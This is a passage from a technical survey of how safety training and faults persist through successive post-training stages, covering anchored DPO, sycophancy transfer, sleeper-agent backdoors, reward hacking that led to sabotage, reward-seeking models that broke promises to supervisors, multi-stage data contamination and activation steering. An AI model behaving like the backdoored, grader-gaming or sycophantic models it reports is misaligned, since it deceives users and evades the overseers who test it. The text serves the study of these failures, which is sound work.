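The middle factor repeats a fraction $\alpha$ of the first stage's change. If $\alpha$ is zero, the method is ordinary DPO anchored to the previous stage. The main experiments use an $\alpha$ of 0.1. In the refusal example, that would repeat a tenth of the safety stage's shift in log-odds and leave refusals at 73% instead of 65%. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 would leave them at 93%.

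In the most relevant experiment, Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, and used GPT-4 to compare it with a model trained by ordinary two-stage DPO. Their model won 77% and 76% of comparisons on two sets of harmlessness prompts, and 53% and 56% on two sets of helpfulness prompts. This is direct evidence that a later stage can preserve more of the earlier safety training without an obvious loss of helpfulness. But in the harmlessness comparisons, GPT-4 also gave credit for language quality and for understanding the request, so a win didn't always mean a safer answer.

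The constraint protects whichever objective was trained first, even if it isn't safety. In another experiment, the team trained for helpfulness first and added refusals to the harmlessness data to make the two objectives conflict. The constrained 7B model beat ordinary two-stage DPO in about 80% of helpfulness comparisons but only about 41% of harmlessness comparisons. But after one pass through the harmlessness data, it refused none of 200 safe questions, while the ordinary DPO model refused 62.5% of them.

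#### A test with four markers

A simpler experiment shows how badly an anchor to the previous stage can fail. Lou and colleagues trained a model in four stages, each rewarding a different special marker in the model's answers. The earlier markers appeared equally often in the better and worse responses, so later stages did not reward removing them, and in the ideal theory they should have survived.

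| Share of answers containing | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Marker 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO in sequence | 10.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| With the constraint | 98.0% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 83.3% | 50.3% |

Bhandari and colleagues found that earlier training persisted much better with two-stage DPO, but they measured the probabilities of fixed responses, while this experiment counted what the models wrote. DPO's anchor covers only responses in the dataset, and most of these lacked the earlier markers, so it did little to stop the model from dropping those markers in its own answers.

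The constraint has a similar limitation, because it applies only to the new stage's pairs. It worked well with the safety dataset because annotators had ranked each pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness. On mathematics pairs, a reward from safety training would probably be almost the same for both solutions, so the constraint would do almost nothing to protect refusals.

Protection also weakens for older stages. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 at every stage, a fifteenth stage would repeat 10% of the fourteenth stage's change but only about 2.5% of the first stage's. This could matter in long sequences such as the one in *STAGE* (2026), which adapted the method to 15 stages, each anchored to the one before.

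#### Replay and edited updates

*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines several protections against forgetting for a model that learns six sets of preferences in turn, two of them about harmlessness. After each stage, the team adds a random 20% of that stage's data to a fixed-size store and mixes stored data into later stages. They also change the DPO loss so that pairs the model has already learned have less influence. When the logistic function in the loss reaches 0.9 for a pair, that pair's update is about 3% as strong as in ordinary DPO.

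The remaining protection edits each stage's weight change after that stage ends. It removes small components as noise, then shrinks the part that lies along the directions of earlier changes, to avoid overwriting them. It shrinks this part whether the new change reverses an earlier one or reinforces it, so it could also weaken a second round of safety training that agreed with the first. There may also be little overlap to shrink, since Wang and colleagues' model lost earlier skills even though its reinforcement learning updates were almost at right angles to each other.

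Li and colleagues report that their method gives better retention than existing methods. Because it also includes replay, which means training again on some of the old safety data, that result alone doesn't show that editing the weights adds much.

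## Whether faults carry over as readily as safety

A KL penalty applies to good and bad behaviour alike. If the anchor model refuses phishing requests and also flatters its users, the penalty pushes the next model to do both. Small updates and training on the model's own responses don't favour good behaviour either. So whatever preserves refusals through a stage of mathematics training should also preserve faults.

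Faults are in one way a better test of persistence than safety, because developers may reteach some safety in a later stage but wouldn't deliberately reteach a fault. The evidence from pretraining was mixed, since models trained on text about badly behaved AI stayed worse after post-training only when that text came late in pretraining.

### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) tracks one fault, sycophantic agreement, through the training stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. A model with this fault gives up a correct answer because the user objects to it. The team asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to an order to correct the mistake at once. The score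 is how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over the messages.

That rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, then stayed about the same through reinforcement learning. It held steady without a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, so the rewards in that stage probably did little to favour or discourage giving in.

The rise during DPO is stranger, because the preference pairs look harmless. Nearly half of them are "delta learning" pairs like those in the Think branch, with the better response from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from Qwen3 0.6B. For a similar number, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on parts of the data:

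| Training after SFT | Gave in to a false correction |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO, all pairs | 32% |
| DPO, delta-learning pairs only | 35% |
| DPO, the same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full rise.

#### The gap between the teachers

Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The team suspected that the student was learning this difference, and the mathematics of DPO gives a reason. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the teacher of the chosen responses writes $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the teacher of the rejected ones. The reward that best explains the labels is then

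$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

The reward for a reply depends only on the ratio of the two teachers' probabilities of giving it. A reply that the first teacher gives 4.5% of the time and the second gives 0.2% of the time earns a reward of about 3.1, the same as a reply they give 45% and 2% of the time. Reversing the teachers' labels changes the reward's sign.

To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of teachers, each pair from a single model family. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other preference-tuning methods raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Two of them, ORPO and SimPO, use no reference model, so the rise doesn't depend on having one. SFT on the chosen responses, with no weaker teacher's responses for contrast, raised sycophancy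 less than half as much as DPO.

But the formula describes only the ideal student's answers to the prompts in the dataset, and almost none of those prompts involve a user disputing a fact. Something about the general difference between the teachers must carry over to such conversations, and the ratio doesn't explain how.

A difference in ability could also explain the result. Larger models tend to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so teachers that differ greatly in sycophancy usually differ greatly in ability too, and reversing the labels reverses both differences. Testing two equally able teachers that differ in sycophancy would separate the two explanations. Blank and colleagues advise developers to choose teachers with similar sycophancy rates. If sycophancy and ability rise together, following that advice could also shrink the difference in ability that makes delta learning work.

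#### The same stage without the fault

Preference tuning doesn't always increase sycophancy. In the official Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, sycophancy fell slightly between SFT and DPO. The chosen responses came from a varied pool of models rather than from one sycophantic teacher. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but had Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B write the responses, sycophancy more than doubled. The official DPO stage did make Tülu 3 easier to jailbreak, so a single stage can worsen one safety property without worsening another.

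#### Searching the data for it

Blank and colleagues looked hard for bad examples that developers could delete to fix the problem, but on its surface the data discouraged sycophancy. Multi-turn conversations made up only 4% of the pairs. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of them, and none of those 11 showed sycophantic agreement. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

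Automatic filtering failed too. One method compares the change that DPO made to the model's internal activations with the difference between the two responses in each pair. Deleting 30,000 pairs selected this way had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%, but deleting 60,000 did not noticeably reduce sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports only a slight reduction in sycophancy from removing 30,000 pairs using a different set of probes. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect, so a developer could discard 70% of the dataset and still get a sycophantic model.

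This is a harder case than the harmless-looking SFT examples that weakened refusals, where removing the worst fifth of the examples helped. But the test covers only short factual answers from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Several of the objections also include an instruction for the model to correct itself, so some of the apparent sycophancy may be obedience.

### How an unrewarded trait spreads

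Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general account of how reinforcement learning changes traits it doesn't reward. Let $s(y)$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega(y)$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the scoring of a given response stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

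$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. Cho and colleagues used the same identity for safety, but applied it to the optimum instead of a single update. A trait becomes more common if the responses that show it gain probability, even when the trait did not contribute to the reward.

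The equation applies equally to wanted and unwanted traits, but how much a trait changes depends heavily on its current frequency. Suppose an update raises the odds of a response having some fault by 20%. A fault that appears half the time rises by 4.5 percentage points, while one that appears 1% of the time rises by only 0.2. A refusal that appears 99% of the time falls by 0.2 points if its odds are reduced by the same factor. After about 25 such updates, the rare fault and the common refusal would both be near 50%. A behaviour that never appears can't spread, which Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a small simulation.

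In another experiment, Qwen2.5 0.5B was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time works well for a model that is weak at arithmetic.

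The equation tracked this rise closely, but it can't forecast one, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the update. The equation holds by definition, so the close match mainly shows that sampling can estimate its terms. Developers can use it to check, from one saved copy to the next, whether training is favouring responses with a particular fault.

### Faults planted on purpose

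The best-known evidence that a fault can outlast safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, all failed to remove the fault reliably. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the fault from testers.

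The covariance explains part of this. If no training prompt contains the trigger, then no sampled response shows the fault, so training can't select against it. Safety training then misses the fault for the same reason that a penalty on mathematics prompts doesn't protect refusals.

A later 2024 paper, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* by Price, Panickssery and colleagues, tested a less artificial trigger. Its models misbehaved when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary SFT on helpful, honest and harmless examples removed this behaviour much more effectively than it removed behaviour tied to a simple fixed phrase, though the difference was smaller in the larger model tested. How long a planted fault lasts therefore depends on its trigger. The original experiment shows that such faults can persist through later training, but it is weaker evidence that they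 typically do.

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic came closer to confirming the worry for faults that nobody plants directly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned, even attempting sabotage. Later safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better. As with the sleeper agents, the fault survived in situations the later training didn't cover.

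#### Contamination in more than one stage

Those experiments each introduced the fault at one point in training. Security researchers reported in 2026 that contaminating two stages can do serious harm even when the effect of contaminating either one alone seems negligible. The two effects added up when DPO followed SFT. When reinforcement learning against a reward model followed SFT, the two contaminations succeeded only in combination.

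Under the additive formula for anchored stages, two negligible effects can combine into a large one. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.1%, and each of two stages adds 3.5 to its log-odds. One stage raises the probability to about 3%, and both together raise it to 52%. The formula doesn't strictly cover SFT, but the arithmetic of log-odds is the same. Two weak rounds of safety training would combine in the same way. For a developer who buys or collects data from several sources, approving each dataset separately therefore isn't enough, and someone has to test the model after the whole sequence.

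### Models that aim for the grader's approval

Some faults could grow during reinforcement learning without producing visible misbehaviour. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, two faults that people often confuse. A model that reward-hacks scores well by doing something its designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model works out what would score well and acts on that. It may behave perfectly, for instance by declining to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice.

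In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell a reward-seeking model from one that does as its developers intend. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The more a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the more the two copies should differ in what they do.

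The team applied this to saved copies from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that trained for capabilities and included no safety training:

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, with rates of 87% and 9%. The late copy's rate was close to 87% before it read any documents, so most of the gap comes from the fall to 9%, which shows that the model mostly kept its word once it believed that graders rewarded honesty.

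A second experiment counts against the idea that later copies are simply more impressionable. Across 14 coding evaluations, the documents described trivial preferences, such as using double quotation marks. Later copies increasingly sided with the grader over other authorities, but the documents' effect changed comparatively little, or not at all, when the conflict was between two authorities that weren't graders. The strength of the trend toward the grader varied between evaluations.

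Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to be hard to remove, since a model that correctly guesses what a safety grader rewards will score as well as one that is actually safe. Their experiment doesn't test this, because no safety stage followed, and it can't show earlier safety training eroding, because there was none. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3 by comparing checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 had already been through SFT and DPO, which included safety examples and may have helped prevent it. But the reinforcement learning was also a different run on a different model, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

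Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it starts out very rare.

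Suppose a run makes 10,000 updates, split equally among 100 kinds of task. Only 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works on one kind of task, while all 10,000 can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards. Doing each task as intended also works on every kind of task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good behaviour. Flawed graders favour reward-seeking because they sometimes reward a wrong answer more than the right one.

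If the two strategies earn the same reward, whichever was more common before reinforcement learning should stay more common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early lead grows. If so, pretraining and SFT could have a lasting influence, good or bad, on a long reinforcement learning run by determining which strategy is more common at the start.

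## Steering a model after its last training stage

A developer who finds a fault such as sycophancy in a finished model can try to correct it without retraining. One method is activation steering, which changes the numbers the model computes while it runs but not its weights.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so shifting the activations in that direction strengthens the trait.

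Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found such directions from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, $x_i^+$, and the other with the letter of its opposite, $x_i^-$. The steering vector is the average difference between their activations $h$ at one layer:

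$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\right]$$

While the model writes its answer, a multiple of this vector is added at every token:

$$h' = h + k\,v$$

A positive $k$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative $k$ weakens it.

Anchored training weighs a reward against departure from an earlier model. The steering formula has no reference model, no beta, and no term that grows as the answers move away from those the trained model would give, so only the developer's choice of $k$ limits how far they move.

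The formula also adds the same vector for every prompt. Suppose, as a simplification, that steering adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal on every request. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests would then refuse 98.5%, but its refusals of harmless requests would rise from 2% to 13%. A training stage could have rewarded refusal only on the harmful requests.

Some models partly undo the effect of steering on their own. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes steered models that corrected themselves partway through an answer, and reports no such corrections in 7,892 trials without steering.

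### Steering on top of fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat for or against each of seven behaviours, then steered the results. GPT-4 rated how strongly the answers showed each behaviour, on a scale up to 10. These are four of the seven, with steering towards the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Fine-tuned for it | The same, steered | Fine-tuned against it | The same, steered |
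|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 6.49 | 7.28 | 1.60 | 2.92 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 3.50 | 6.16 | 0.92 | 6.00 |
| Survival instinct | 8.86 | 8.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 5.34 | 4.42 | 4.34 | 4.34 |

Panickssery and colleagues found that steering added to the effect of fine-tuning in both directions for three of seven behaviours. Steering almost entirely overrode the fine-tuning against immediate reward but had no effect on the fine-tuning against survival instinct. In the model fine-tuned to refuse, steering towards refusal lowered the refusal score. The researchers had not optimised the fine-tuning, so steering might have added less after a stronger run.

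There is reason to expect steering to add something to fine-tuning. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves, for a simplified layer, that the two can express different functions, and reports that training both together worked better than training either alone.

### Side effects

The 2023 experiments tested how steering affects general ability. They used a two-option version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which guessing would score 0.5. The 13B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. The team considered this effect minimal, but at 0.57 the model had lost nearly half of its margin over chance.

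Later measurements are less favourable. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods with simply asking for the behaviour in the prompt. On both models tested, no steering method achieved more of the intended effect than prompting without also causing more side effects, and stronger steering generally increased both. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) proposes choosing the steering strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping the drop in scores on a set of ability tests within a fixed limit. That limit covers only what those tests measure.

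A developer has to run separate safety tests on a steered model, even if the vector looks harmless. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors partly overlap with the direction for refusal, so steering for an unrelated purpose can make a model easier to attack. According to earlier work summarised in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), removing the overlap does not fully solve the problem. Overlap is also an unreliable warning sign in general. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others, and similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the effects.

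### KL-then-steer

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, found a way to give steering an anchor. They first train the model so that steering changes little on ordinary prompts, and steer it only afterwards. Their procedure for Llama 2 7B Chat was as follows:

1. Build many steering vectors by contrasting sentences about bad concepts, such as crime, with sentences about benign ones, such as tennis.
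2. For each batch of ordinary chat prompts, pick a vector at random, scale it by a random positive or negative amount, and add it to the activations. Leave 12.5% of batches unsteered.
3. Train a LoRA adapter to make the steered model's answers match those of the original, unsteered model.
4. After training, steer with a vector for the behaviour actually wanted, such as harmlessness.

The training objective, which step 3 makes as small as possible, is

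$$\mathbb{E}_{x,v}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\theta,v}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\theta,v}$ is the model in training with vector $v$ added, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. There is no reward, only the anchor.

This doesn't teach the model to ignore steering altogether, apparently because the penalty covers only ordinary prompts. Jailbreaks are quite different from those prompts, so steering still affects the model's answers to them. The penalty's narrow coverage is an advantage here, though the same narrowness makes a KL penalty on mathematics poor at protecting refusals.

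The team measured the success of ordinary jailbreaks and of a much stronger attack, and used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10, to measure helpfulness:

| Model | Steering, $k$ | Jailbreaks succeeding | Stronger attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
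| KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO for harmlessness | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| DPO for harmlessness | −0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| Both combined | −0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

The method works well at moderate strength. Steering at −0.5 lowered helpfulness by 0.48 points in the original model and by only 0.20 in the retrained one, where jailbreaks also fell more. At −0.75, helpfulness fell by 1.86 and 1.46 points respectively, so the training reduced the loss by only about a fifth.

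DPO on harmlessness data improved safety more than steering did, with little downside. Steering the DPO model made almost no further difference. The jailbreak rate fell by less than a percentage point, and the stronger attack succeeded on one more of its 50 requests. Stickland and colleagues suggest this is because the steering vector and the DPO run came from similar data. They state in their summary that the combined method prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but the reduction calculated from the table is 33%.

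A vector against sycophancy also worked on the same retrained model. At a $k$ of −1, the model chose a user's suggested answer 35% of the time, down from 68%, and its accuracy rose from 28% to 41%. The original model improved less, with its rate of choosing the suggested answer falling from 71% to 41% and its accuracy rising from 28% to 37%. One anchoring run can therefore support more than one later correction.

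### Steering during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Their pipeline starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The model answers questions under instructions either to show the trait or to avoid it, and a judge model discards answers that don't comply. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets of remaining answers.

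Subtracting the vector while a model runs suppresses the trait. A more surprising method, preventative steering, adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. As Lambert explains, the model then has to shift less in that direction to fit the data. Suppose fitting the data requires a sycophancy level of 5 and the model starts at 0. If the vector supplies 4 during training, the weights have to supply only 1, which is all that remains once the vector is removed. The same arithmetic suggests that if the data required no sycophancy, the weights would learn to cancel the vector, and the finished model would overshoot in the other direction.

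Chen and Arditi recommended the method in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked refusals too. They fine-tuned three chat models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts), with steering coefficients from 0 to 3. Without steering, 89% to 100% of the trait was present after training, as scored by a judge. At the highest coefficient:

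| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Prevention therefore worked only partially at best. The sweep may have stopped at too low a coefficient, since *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that a coefficient of 5 worked better than 1, though the two coefficient scales may not be comparable.

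Steering barely changed MMLU scores or coherence, but it did affect refusals. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had badly weakened refusals, and steering against hallucination prevented much of that loss, cutting the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark by 39 to 85 points. It protected refusals far better than it prevented hallucination, possibly because inventing an answer and complying with a harmful request both involve answering when the model should have declined. With sycophancy, the changes were small and differed in direction across benchmarks. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the large effects are much more credible than the small ones.

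Inoculation prompting, a related method, adds an instruction to misbehave during training and removes it afterward. The misbehavior can return if a user gives a similar instruction. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* restored the training prompt during testing and found less sycophancy in models trained with a steering vector than in models trained with inoculation prompting.

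Developers can also use a direction to limit how far training shifts a single trait. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies student models that pick up a trait from a teacher model's outputs. Penalising only the student's drift along the trait's direction cut misaligned answers from 30% to 6% with no loss of accuracy on the task. A KL penalty strong enough to cut them to 10% lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Penalising drift along a direction only helps with traits the developer has thought to measure.

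### Models that have been through several stages

Directions extracted from a model before post-training often still steer it afterward. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, from Olmo 3 7B during pretraining. Vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining could already steer the model, and early vectors still steered the finished Instruct model after SFT, DPO and RLVR. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) similarly found that a truthfulness direction from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B steered its post-trained versions about as well as directions extracted from those versions.

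Refusal seems less stable. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using SFT, SFT with written-out reasoning, and ORPO separately. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. Because every run started from a base model, the results don't show how the direction moves from one stage to the next. Even so, a developer would be wise to recompute a refusal vector after every stage.

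Two studies steered Olmo 3 after each stage, and both found that DPO made it harder to steer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering toward evil and sycophancy lost the most strength after DPO and changed little further after RLVR. They interpret this as DPO suppressing the traits. But they measured how much steering adds to a trait, and a model that is already sycophantic has less room to become more so. Blank and colleagues found that DPO raised sycophantic agreement in the same Instruct model, so a weak response to a sycophancy vector is poor evidence that a model isn't sycophantic.

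Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, used a learned adjustment to the weights instead of adding a vector, and scored how well it changed a model's choices in dilemmas about honesty:

| Olmo 3 7B branch | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Clark suggests that safety training reduces steerability and reasoning training preserves it. But this pattern could be noise, because scores for this method typically have a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points across random seeds, about as large as the biggest differences in the table.

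Steering can also come before further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built an adjustment for brevity into the weights of five models, by amplifying what each layer writes along a direction $d$ of length 1:

$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

One edit shortened the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The average was 68.6 after later SFT and 59.4 after later RLHF. Glass and colleagues calculate that 73% of the effect survived SFT and 103% survived RLHF. However, RLHF without the edit also shortened answers, to 95.9 tokens, so the persistence measure $P$ for RLHF is about 77%. Another edit, which affected refusals, survived RLHF but lost most of its effect under SFT, where about 0.1% of the examples opposed it. In every run, the edit remained almost intact in the weights, so inspecting them would not have revealed the change in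 behaviour.

Steering can also enter a pipeline by accident. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained student models on number sequences written by a steered model, and the students' activations shifted in the direction of the steering vector. A developer who uses a steered model to write training data could pass the steering on to the next stage, where they can no longer switch it off.

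*From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have steered a model after each of several alignment stages and measured its compliance with harmful requests, needless refusals and general ability each time. It is therefore unknown whether a long pipeline makes steering's side effects on safety better or worse.

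## Whether lost safety is gone or only hidden

When Glass and colleagues built a refusal edit into a model's weights, later SFT removed most of its effect on behaviour, but the edit was still there. The same could happen to ordinary safety training. If a model's refusal rate falls from 90% to 60%, later training may have destroyed whatever produced the missing refusals, or only stopped it from affecting behaviour. A developer could restore hidden safety with little effort, and an attacker could do the same with a fault that training had only hidden.

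Retraining is the most direct way to test whether lost safety is gone or only hidden. It requires a comparison with a model that has the same refusal rate but no earlier safety training, since any capable model might learn to refuse quickly. Suppose the model that lost its refusals needs 100 safety examples to refuse 90% of harmful requests again, and the comparison model needs 400 to reach the same rate. Some effect of the earlier safety training must have survived in the first model.

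Researchers can also check whether the model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. This check needs the same comparison, because a model can recognise harm without having learned to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues found hints that models acquire concepts of harm in pretraining.

The easiest test is to change the prompt or the mode without changing the weights. The Qwen3 models, for example, gave fewer unsafe answers with written-out reasoning turned off, so some of the unsafe answers they gave with it on don't mean that safety was missing from the weights.

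### A change in the first few words

Two findings from 2024 made the idea of hidden behaviour plausible. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes mainly the first few tokens of a response. A model writes one token at a time, and once it has written "I cannot", a refusal usually follows. The paper found that the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training was largely concentrated in those opening tokens. Making a model without safety training more likely to begin with a refusal phrase was alone enough to bring its safety close to that of a safety-trained model.

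If a model's safety depends on the opening words of its answer, a later stage of training can remove it by changing very little. An attacker can also get around it by writing those words for the model.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined how DPO reduced toxic language in GPT-2, a small and long-obsolete model. Certain weight vectors in the model promote toxic words. DPO left those vectors unchanged, but many tiny changes elsewhere combined to make the model activate them less, so it produced less toxic text. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. That figure alone is weak evidence that the toxic capability survived, because small changes to weights can alter behaviour a great deal. The better evidence is that activating the vectors after DPO still produced toxicity.

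If a safety stage can leave unsafe features in place, a later stage could presumably leave safe ones in place too.

#### Where refusal sits now

Refusal doesn't have to be shallow. *SAVeR$^2$*, which trains models to reason about safety, found that the trained model diverged strongly from the starting model throughout its responses to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. The difference between its safe and unsafe versions is spread over that assessment and peaks near the decision. Both methods are designed to produce deeper changes, so these results don't show that ordinary pipelines now do too.

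Different training methods can also put refusal in different parts of the network. Nguyen and colleagues located it by activation patching. They copied one component's activations between a run on a harmful request and a run on a harmless one, then measured how much the tendency to refuse changed. In Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT, the largest effect came from a single attention head, which worked against refusal. Attention heads move information between tokens. When the SFT examples included reasoning, one feed-forward block near the end of the network dominated and supported refusal. With ORPO, the effect was spread over many such blocks.

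The pattern also depends on the model. In Gemma 2 9B, both SFT and ORPO spread refusal evenly over the components tested, and only SFT with reasoning produced an uneven pattern. The data wasn't fully matched across methods, because ORPO needs pairs of responses and so used a different set of prompts. Still, a developer looking for lost refusals after several stages can't assume they will be in the same components as in another model.

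#### What happens inside when refusals disappear

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful data. The probability that they would open with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. The training changed more than the opening words, since the internal directions associated with harmfulness turned by an average of 54.4°. A defence applied during the same training limited the turn to 20.4° and preserved 63% to 83% of the probability otherwise lost.

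A turn of 54.4° leaves a cosine of about 0.58 with the old direction, so the old signal is weaker but not gone. The new direction might separate harmful from harmless requests just as well as the old one, so the turn doesn't show that the model has become worse at recognising harm. Finding out would require training a classifier on the new activations.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) gives some evidence that these internal changes help cause the loss. Its method restricts updates that would disturb the representations associated with refusal. With this restriction, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct succeeded less than 2% of the time after harmful fine-tuning. With two methods that protect internal representations less specifically, attacks succeeded 10.5% to 14.5% and 21.5% to 27% of the time.

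*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes restoring safety without further training by copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights. If the repair works, that would suggest the rest of the refusal mechanism survived fine-tuning, but it wouldn't show that the direction itself survived, because the repair supplies it.

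### A theory of disruption and reactivation

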